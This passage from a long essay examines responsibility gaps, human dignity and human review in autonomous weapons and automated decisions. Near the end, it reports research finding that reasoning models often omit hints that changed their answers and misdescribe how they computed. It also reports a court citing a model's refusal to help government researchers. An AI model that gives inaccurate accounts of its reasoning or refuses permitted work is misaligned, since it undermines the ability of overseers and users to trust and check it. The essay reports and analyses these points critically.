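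Sparrow's first premise is that a war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought this was the least respect we owe our enemies, and that without it we treat them like vermin. He also thought the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in war, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thought this lack of responsibility was part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

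He then considered whom we might blame for the bombing. If the programmers were careless, they are at fault. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in that case the army took the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

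Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argued that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's order does not determine whom it kills, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her.

That leaves the machine. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we learned it was innocent. Sparrow did not believe machines would ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle in place of a soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

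Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer fully for them. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, the weapons would likewise have too much autonomy for us to blame the commander fairly and too little for us to blame the weapon. An army could still punish the commander, but that would be unjust.

The argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. Sparrow thought those that existed in 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so he would probably have held the major responsible for what her munition hit. He could not say exactly when a weapon stops being merely unpredictable and starts to choose. He wrote that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". Campaigners who want to ban a munition that dives on radar signals therefore need another argument,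 or a clearer account of where the middle position begins.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians, the engineer is responsible, and the weapon is only a tool. A responsibility gap can arise only in a hard case, where the weapon does harm although nobody acted maliciously or carelessly.

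The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control even in hard cases. If a commander can either deploy a weapon that might kill the wrong people or leave it in storage, where it will kill nobody, she controls whether it does harm. She does not need to control whom it attacks.

Himmelreich's argument covers only cases in which holding the weapon back carries no such risk. A Patriot commander facing a ballistic missile isn't in that position, because people may die if she does not fire. He also deliberately leaves aside what the commander knows. Suppose the manufacturer assured the major that her munition could never mistake a civilian radar for a military one. She controlled the launch, but she has a good excuse if the munition then hits the airfield. To blame her fairly, we need to show that she understood the risk or should have, which is the point of the tracing condition.

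The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much. Champagne (2025) describes Königs's view and argues against it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. According to Königs, a manufacturer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. People therefore still have a reason to be careful, and a gap remains only where everyone was careful.

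Champagne replies that Königs contradicts himself, because responsibility is good and a gap is its absence, so admitting a gap means admitting a problem. In the same way, calling an event a calamity already implies that it harmed someone. This argument shows at most that a gap is regrettable. Suppose that an army's machines wrongly kill ten civilians in a year and nobody is to blame, whereas its soldiers would have wrongly killed a hundred and courts could have identified the culprits. Someone who regrets that nobody is to blame for the ten deaths may still choose the machines.

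Sparrow could not accept autonomous weapons if they typically left no one responsible for wrongful deaths, because he made responsibility a necessary condition of fighting justly. His objection is therefore mostly categorical, since it would forbid even a machine that wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers do. That position is hard to defend to the people whom the machine would have spared. But Sparrow also argued that wars would be fought far more brutally without prosecutions for war crimes. That reason is contingent, because an army whose machines hardly ever commit war crimes has less need to deter them.

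Champagne also makes the responsibility gap rarer than he seems to intend. He thinks it arises only if a machine is autonomous in a sense close to free will, and he says nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. He cites Matthias's lift as a real example of the gap, but the lift was only optimizing for short waiting times, the goal its maker had set.

Other writers doubt the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes two replacements, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice because the two problems need different remedies. The major who had not heard about the update to her munition's signal library needed a briefing, while a crew whose weapon fires before they can react needs a slower weapon or permission to turn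 it off. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, including the importance we give to attitudes such as resentment, rather than to advanced technology.

### Settling in advance who will answer

If nobody is responsible by default, somebody could agree to be. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person can accept blame for a robot's actions before it does anything. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm an AI has caused simply through a speech act, such as declaring that they do. This might ease Sparrow's worry about treating the commander unfairly, because she would have volunteered, and it would give the victims somebody to address. But a father who offers to serve his son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of the son's crime, and a court that cares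 about guilt should refuse the offer.

Compensation is easier to arrange because the law can make somebody pay without finding anyone guilty. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for deaths, injuries and damaged property caused by a defect even if nobody was negligent. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help the woman who was refused a loan for her van or the forklift driver whose CV nobody read.

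Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also settles who answers for a machine's decisions. Once it is fully in force, which the government planned for 2027, the person in the driver's seat will not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself. An authorised company will answer to the regulator for the car's driving. Parliament could assign responsibility this way because it licenses the cars and knows who sells them.

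Military law is a less exact fit. According to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the legal scholar Neha Jain has surveyed existing doctrines that might fill the gap. One candidate is command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*, Oimann considers whether this doctrine, developed for relations between people, could cover autonomous weapons. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the commander herself was reckless in launching the weapon, which again depends on what she knew.

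### Blame and answerability

Matthias began by distinguishing two meanings of "responsible". It can mean that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others may rightly blame or praise her. He and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame after a harm. American lawyers who write about automated decisions by governments and companies are more interested in the first meaning, answerability, and they want it while the decision can still change.

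Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) takes its name from the constitutional rule that the US government may not deprive people of liberty or property without fair procedure, which usually includes notice and a chance to be heard. One of her main examples was Colorado's public benefits computer system. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it denied benefits to people who were entitled to them. In effect, the programmers had changed the law without debate. Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and she wanted officials who heard appeals to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's output.

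In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge decisions made by AI. They classified such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also substantive rights. The second distinction matters to the woman applying for a loan because Article 22 of the GDPR lets her contest the refusal but does not specify what she must show for the bank to reverse it.

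She could get a satisfactory answer even if nobody was to blame. If the program confused her with a namesake because of a rare fault that no one could have foreseen, the case would fall into the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. But a credit officer could still tell her what went wrong, correct the file and approve the loan.

Blaming the right person can also fail to help the person harmed. If the bank dismisses the manager who chose the faulty program, the loan applicant may read about it in a newspaper and still have no loan and no explanation. Similarly, a court-martial could convict the major of recklessly attacking an airfield and never explain to the dead mechanic's family why the munition was there.

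An army can hardly be fully answerable to someone it is about to kill, because he can't ask for its reasons and reply to them before the missile arrives. The nearest equivalents are surrender, which works only if the weapon recognises it, and the warning that the law of war requires before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. His relatives may later get the reasons that Sparrow thought they were owed, but nobody can reverse the decision. The "accountability" in the Geneva talks therefore has little to do with the right to contest an automated decision.

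Even if machines improved, someone or something would still have to answer for their decisions, but it is not clear that this must be a human. If the program gave its real reasons, accepted evidence that she was in hospital in March and reversed its refusal, she would have most of what Citron, Kaminski and Urban wanted. She would still need a person if she thought the rule itself was wrong, for instance because it counted late payments from years ago. Under Moor's idea of continuing responsibility, the people who run the program have a duty to consider such complaints.

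The person who answers her needs to be reachable, know the reasons for the decision and have the power to change it. It is fair to blame someone only if they understood the risk and had a real choice about taking it. At the bank, the first person might be a credit officer at a branch and the second a manager at head office. A rule that only requires a "human in the loop" does not guarantee that anyone meets either set of conditions.

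### The moral crumple zone

A rule can also leave a person taking blame that belongs to others. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and the one they relied on instead misled them. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps that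 had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that concentrating on them draws attention away from the people who designed the control room, the managers who knew about the clogging and kept the plant running, and the regulators who tolerated poor maintenance.

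She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. When Elish wrote, it was still possible that the driver would be charged. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but sounded an alert only in the last fraction of a second. The alert left the driver almost no time to react, though Uber's managers had had months to decide how the car should behave in such a case.

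Blame can also move away from people. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. Weizenbaum had the same fear about officials during the Vietnam War. A commander whose operator only nominally supervises the machine can blame the machine for choosing the target and the operator for allowing it.

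### Eight seconds to veto

Suppose a lieutenant supervises a weapon that searches a road for rocket launchers. When it detects a possible launcher, it shows her an image and a confidence figure, then attacks eight seconds later unless she cancels. In one hour it shows her forty images, which gives her at most five minutes and twenty seconds to examine them all. The thirty-first shows a lorry carrying drainpipes, which the weapon classifies as a launcher with 91% confidence. She does not cancel, and the weapon kills the driver.

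Matthias's conditions suggest that it would usually be unfair to blame her. She had an alternative, since she could have cancelled, but she did not know the facts, and eight seconds was too short to ask a scout. An investigator might say that she should have cancelled whenever she was unsure. That criticism would be reasonable if the army had told her to do so and accepted the result. If it would have replaced an officer who cancelled thirty attacks out of forty, she had little choice. The judgment would change if the pipes were obvious in the image and she was looking at her phone.

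The commander who set the eight-second limit is a better candidate for blame. She had weeks to think about it, and she could have tested how often her officers recognised a lorry full of pipes in images. Himmelreich's argument applies to her if she could have left the weapon in storage without putting anyone at risk. If the launchers were shelling a town every day, her choice was harder, but she still decided how much time her officers had to look.

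An inquiry would probably begin with the commander if the lieutenant had not been there. Because she was, it begins with a log entry showing that the operator did not cancel, and it may end there. Her presence therefore makes it less likely that the right person will answer for the driver's death, though the army can truthfully say that a human supervised every attack.

Requiring her approval for each attack would help only if the weapon waited until she was satisfied, which would give her time to call the scout. Some launchers would escape during the delay, and the commander would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Sparrow doubted that armies would accept such delays for long. He expected that faster combat and enemy jamming of the links between weapons and their supervisors would push armies towards letting the weapons decide. He also worried about human decisions that depend on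 a computer's reading of the situation, such as those of a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe.

If the driver's widow asks why he died, the lieutenant can say only that she saw a shape on a screen for eight seconds and did not press a button. The commander could explain why the weapon was searching that road, how often she expected it to be wrong and why she thought the risk was worth taking. Those are the reasons he died, though the widow may find them monstrous.

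## Dignity: being judged by someone who understands

The commander's reasons might be enough for the widow, but her husband had a complaint of his own. Nobody who understood what his life was worth had considered his life before the weapon killed him. He could have made the same complaint if the pipes had been a rocket launcher and he had been a lawful target. Human Rights Watch makes it on behalf of everyone autonomous weapons might attack, objecting that these machines lack the "capacity to understand or respect the true value of a human life" and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

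Weizenbaum objected to computer judges for a similar reason. He thought an alien intelligence would decide on a basis nobody should accept. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually call this reason dignity, one of the ethical considerations dropped from the Geneva text in September 2026. Dignity matters in civilian life too, because many people want a human being to hear them even when the computer is right.

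### A considered decision in each case

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separated two questions that people often confuse: whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well, and whether it ought to make them at all. He thought it ought not to, however well it performed.

He began with the law of war, which needs far more interpretation than the rules of chess. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC has published guidance on what counts. The act must be likely to cause serious enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A farmer who shoots a soldier causes serious harm directly. But if he was defending his family from soldiers who had come to rob them, he was not acting to help the other side, and he keeps his protection. An attacker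 has to understand why the farmer fired to know that he is still protected.

A clever enough machine might learn to see it too, so this part of the argument is contingent. Asaro's other premise is about what justice is, and he described due process as the right to question the rules and their application to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. On this view human judgment is part of justice, as players are part of a football match, so a program that always reached the right verdict would still not have done justice. This reason is categorical, and it sets a high standard for the human. Asaro wanted an informed and considered decision in every use of force, and he thought that a poorly trained operator who confirms a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton.

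The comparison with a trial fits police shootings better than battles. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep in his tent, without knowing his name or letting him argue. If we owed everyone we kill in war something like a hearing, human soldiers would routinely deny it, and an artillery crew could deny it to dozens of people at once.

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who called for a moratorium in 2013, relied less on courts. He wrote in his report that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have power over life and death. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey summarises his later work in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Heyns argued that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, and that the target becomes an object to destroy, with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He also thought that autonomous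 weapons harm the dignity of the people in whose name an army kills, because those people lose the chance to make a moral decision.

What the human must do depends on whose dignity is at stake. A target can appeal to somebody's humanity only if that person can see him and hold fire, so a commander who finished deliberating before launch doesn't give him that chance. Even when someone can see him and hold fire, the appeal may be theoretical, since a man on a drone operator's screen often doesn't know that anyone is watching. For the dignity of the citizens at home, an officer's careful thought before launch might be enough.

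### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focused more on the killer's reasons than on the victim's standing. They argued that nobody can write moral judgment down as a list of rules. Someone who judges well may revise her principles when they lead to an appalling result, or notice that something matters even though no rule mentions it. They thought a machine could not do this even in principle, because it lacks abilities such as moral imagination or moral experience.

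Machine learning has weakened this argument, because programmers no longer have to write the rules. A system that learns from millions of examples can respond to features that nobody listed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the system still has no moral experience. But then their case would depend on moral experience, as Weizenbaum's did when he wrote about a child learning what comfort is, and the point about rules would add little.

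In their other argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine might choose as well as a good soldier, or better. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group and gets his chance when his country fights a just war against them. He enlists, kills only enemy soldiers and obeys every rule. Most people still feel that something is wrong with what he does. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think he does not act for the right reasons, and that a machine never does because it cannot act for moral reasons at all.

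The racist is an awkward comparison because he has a terrible reason and the machine has none. A closer comparison would be a soldier who feels nothing about his targets and shoots whenever the rules permit it. Many people would be uneasy about him too, but partly because they would expect him to break the rules when nobody was looking. A machine that reliably followed the rules would not deserve that suspicion.

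It is also unclear whose reasons count. A bullet has no reasons, so we look at those of the person who fired it. If the machine cannot act for reasons, perhaps the major acts through it, and her reasons may be excellent. The argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser requires a machine that replaces a soldier's judgment without having any of its own, which is close to the middle position that Sparrow found hard to describe.

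They claimed only that a machine's moral decisions are deficient in at least one respect. Their reason is categorical because no improvement in the machine would remove it, but a stronger reason could still outweigh it. An army could accept their argument and still deploy a weapon that saved enough lives. Their objection also applies to a human operator who approves each attack out of boredom or fear of his superiors, so putting him in the loop would not supply what the machine lacks.

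### A checkpoint at night

According to Sharkey, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has been the main critic of the emphasis on dignity in this debate. He complained that people use the word for the whole of morality, or merely to express horror. He restricted it to individuals and to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends.

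Birnbacher then asked whose rights an autonomous weapon would violate. He thought civilians were the most likely victims, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though many conscripts can't. He argued that living under a weapon that is unpredictable and bad at telling civilians from soldiers might cause dread severe enough to violate dignity, much as torture does. He did not think being killed by a machine was demeaning in itself. Missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause that dread too. The dread might also ease if autonomous weapons proved good at sparing civilians, so this objection depends on how the weapons perform.

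In the 2018 ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems*, Ariadna Pop doubted that campaigners had explained what they meant by dignity. As Sharkey reports, Pop considered Kant's account, in which dignity rests on the human ability to make one's own choices. Any weapon that harms people interferes with that ability. She also considered the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that dignity is a noble rank that we now give to everybody. On that view, being killed by a lesser entity might be an insult, but Pop pointed out that opponents of the weapons do not argue this.

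A German case suggests that a person can suffer the same indignity from a human decision. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner in certain circumstances. It held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as objects and depriving them of their rights. The defence minister would have given the order, perhaps in anguish, so being treated as an object can't simply mean that a machine made the decision.

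Suppose a family drives towards a military checkpoint at night and the father misses the signal to stop. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier has two seconds to decide whether the car is carrying a bomb. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, pointed out that a machine can be sacrificed where we would not expect a person to sacrifice themselves. It could therefore hold fire until the threat was certain. Respecting people includes taking care not to kill them by mistake. If such machines killed half as many families as soldiers did, the people in the car would have good reason to prefer a machine, and it would be hard to persuade them that a soldier would better protect their dignity.

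The soldier might also see a child in the back seat and lower his rifle, even though his orders allow him to fire. Campaigners are right to value that possibility. But whether soldiers show compassion more often than they panic is a factual question, so an argument that relies on their compassion is contingent on the answer, even if it uses the word "dignity".

Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons can offend human dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. She supports a ban on autonomous weapons but advised its other supporters not to rely on dignity alone. Readers who find death by machine uniquely degrading may think she conceded too much, but they still have to explain why being killed by the major's munition is more degrading than being killed by a gunner shelling a trench.

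### Each case on its own facts

In civilian life, the person affected by a decision can often speak before it takes effect, so an understanding judge can take what they say into account. Reuben Binns, who studies computing and regulation, explained why this might matter in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He used "individual justice" to mean judging each case on its own facts, without generalising from other cases. A scoring program has to generalise. With more data it can sort people into smaller groups, but it still scores the van buyer's late payments by what late payments have meant for others. A loan officer can learn that she was in hospital in March and decide that her late payments mean something else, even if no rule mentions hospitals.

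Binns accepted that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as consistency. American sentencing shows how much consistency can suffer. Federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory and gave judges more room to consider each defendant. Huq cites a study that found differences between judges had doubled, so a defendant could get six months more for drawing a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. A defendant can't tell whether a judge who looks closely at him is considering his circumstances or reacting to his appearance.

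Huq doubted that generalising separates machines from people, since good human judgment relies on it too, and designers can give a program information about the individual. He did find one setting in which statistics about other cases are a poor basis for a decision. In an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, your laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, so from another room you can reasonably believe that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees it has better evidence in one respect, because she would have noticed if it had been red. If it turns out to have been red, your mistake was just bad luck, but hers needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight. A court that punished people on statistical evidence like yours would punish some of them whatever they had done, so they would have less reason to obey the law.

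The bank should therefore use the applicant's own record, not the habits of people like her, to establish whether her March payment was late. Judging whether she will repay a new loan requires a prediction, and Huq saw no obvious objection to basing predictions on statistics about others. He thought most current government uses of machine learning were predictive.

Her hospital stay is also relevant to the prediction, so the bank could add a question about illness to its form. Binns could reply that no form covers everything. But if the missing question matters only because it leads to wrong refusals, individual justice is a way of being accurate, and a program with better questions might provide it. The reason for human judgment is categorical only if the bank owes the applicant its attention even when that attention wouldn't change the decision.

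### Huq's alternative

Huq considered whether any general reason could support a right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning, for example in bail and welfare cases. He thought accuracy could not, because machines will often make fewer errors overall on tasks that both humans and machines can perform, and a human reviewer can add new errors.

Huq thought the argument from dignity may be wrong to assume that a human decision shows a person more respect. A welfare applicant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in a few minutes and may dislike her on sight, whereas a machine would not treat her with contempt. Huq noted that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He suspected that the wish for a human being might be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may see nothing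 remarkable in decisions made without one.

Huq gave more attention to the argument that people should be able to give reasons to somebody who can act on them. His test case was Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq answered that people whom the program had rightly refused would appeal too, and that whether someone appeals might depend more on wealth or education than on the merits of the case. A reviewer can't easily tell which applicants were wrongly refused, and each mistaken reversal may give an undeserving person a benefit that somebody else needed. He preferred to correct the data for everyone.

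Huq also rejected the claim that human decisions come with reasons while machine decisions do not. The Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. A program's designers have reasons for the data and aims they choose, although they make those choices long before the applicant arrives. Some people may hope that an official will show mercy, but Huq pointed out that nobody has a right to it.

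Huq tentatively proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the program would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's common standards. He left open what it would take to satisfy due process, privacy and equality. He favoured audits and testing of whole systems over human review of single cases.

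His point about welfare offices is a good reply to the claim that people always feel more respected by a person than by a machine. It doesn't address the view that officials owe people their consideration whether or not the encounter is pleasant. If officials do owe this, an applicant could still choose the machine, as a defendant may plead guilty without a trial. Under his alternative, Catherine Taylor could also lose her housing assistance by mistake and have no grounds for complaint, if the system that classified her was excellent. He thought that an error does not by itself show a legal or moral wrong, and that we should ask whether the system was flawed.

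Huq reserved one kind of decision for people, those with an ethical or normative component. He thought that machines should not make such decisions now or in the foreseeable future, and that many questions in civil and criminal trials have such a component. He and Weizenbaum would therefore both keep human judges, but Huq's reason depends on what machines can do, so it could stop applying if they improve.

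### The clerk who cannot change the answer

Even if the law assigns a person to the applicant's case, that person may not be the one who decides it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person really influences a case from whether they appear to. Together these two questions give four categories, and the van loan could fall into any of them.

| | A person can influence the result | Nobody can influence the result |
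|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: an officer hears her and may lend against the score | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: an officer hears her, then reads out the program's refusal |
| **No person seems to be involved** | *Faux automation*: the website refuses her, but an unseen employee made the choice | *Full automation*: the website refuses her and everyone knows that a program decided |

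"Skeuomorphic" is a designer's word for a feature that survives only as an ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The paper's example of a person in this role is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who insists on a paper insurance card. The driver assumes that a good enough argument might persuade him, but he has no authority to make exceptions. A bank officer with no authority may do more harm than a website, because the applicant has told him about her illness, believes she has been heard and may not look for anyone else. In the opposite case, an unseen employee makes a decision that appears automated, so she blames the algorithm for what a person did and may campaign against the wrong thing.

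Appearances can still matter for their own sake. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a family's distress when a hospital used a robot to tell a patient that he was dying. A human doctor was speaking through the robot's video screen, so the family's objection was to how the patient received the prognosis, not to a machine having made it. A bank might similarly let a program decide on an application and send a kind officer to tell the applicant the result. That would treat her well, provided the officer told her that he could not change the result and who could.

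### When the machine gives reasons

Programs can now write fluent reasons for their verdicts, and Moor thought that justifications should count heavily where the standards are fuzzy. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested one such program, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The experimenters had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the decision under appeal agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when prompted to behave more like a human judge.

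Someone who wants an understanding judge might count this against the model. But the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, so the judges' warmth towards one man was unfair to the other. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, also found that the judges discussed the law but not the defendant in their written reasons, so a defendant who reads them learns little about why he won or lost.

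Models have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Another Anthropic study that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a model added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum while separately working out its last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models have since replaced these and may report their reasoning more faithfully, but a court would have to check whether the one it used did.

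If engineers solved this problem, a program could answer to the woman with the van for its refusal. Asaro would still object, because he thinks justice needs human judgment whatever the reasons are.

Brennan-Marquez and the law professor Stephen Henderson offer a different explanation of what would be missing. They argue that in a society of equals, the people who judge should also be open to judgment. A magistrate could be tried and a loan officer could apply for a loan, but a program will never do either. This reason is categorical, and unlike Weizenbaum's, it doesn't depend on how much the judge understands. It does require the judge to decide the case herself, since it doesn't help the defendant that a clerk could also be judged if the clerk only passes on a verdict. The argument fits some existing courts badly, because adults judge children, and a citizen who rejects an asylum claim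 will probably never have to make one.

People also sometimes prefer that nobody judge them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the problem of a lifeboat from which one passenger must go overboard to save the rest, where drawing lots may be the best way to choose. Weizenbaum meant it as an insult when he compared computer judges to a coin-flipper, but a passenger who loses the draw at least knows that nobody judged his life to be worth less than the others. Drawing lots suits the lifeboat because the passengers have equal claims, but it would not suit a trial.

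## Error: whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Drawing lots suits the lifeboat partly because people don't expect the draw to be right in the way they expect a scoring program or a weapon to be. The most common reason for having a person oversee such a machine is that it will sometimes be wrong. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) examines the claims that link human oversight to fairness, the first of which is that people can reduce bias and error in AI systems.

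This reason for human review holds only if a machine with a reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the machine alone. It could fail because the machine has become so good that there is little left to correct. It could also fail with a bad machine, if reviewers miss most of the errors or spoil as many good results as they repair.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was based partly on a reason of this kind. The department already used Anthropic's model Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January 2026 it asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous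 weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. He thought that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that better AI makes it worse because it can assemble scattered records into a picture of somebody's whole life. He objected to the weapons because today's systems make too many mistakes and lack the judgment of trained troops. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and he wrote that it had not accepted.

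By his definition, fully autonomous weapons take humans "out of the loop entirely", so a weapon that gives a lieutenant eight seconds to veto each attack might not qualify. If so, his refusal relies on someone like her to catch the errors that worried him.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Anthropic wanted the limits in writing. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the department's latest contract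 language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department shut the company out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled, in *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process. The court noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

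In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), so the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the government did have to show this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on two incidents, one in which Claude declined to help researchers at a government agency and one in which Anthropic objected that an operation the Department of War might carry out would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation.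 According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Amodei feared a model that would attack the wrong people, and the department feared one that would stop working when soldiers needed it. The two rulings depended on questions of retaliation, procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk", and did not settle how often Claude would choose a wrong target or how many of those targets a soldier would catch.

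On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and the California ruling stays in force.

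### Recruiters who knew the program was biased

Researchers can measure how well people catch a machine's errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gave 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany a task much like the warehouse recruiter's.

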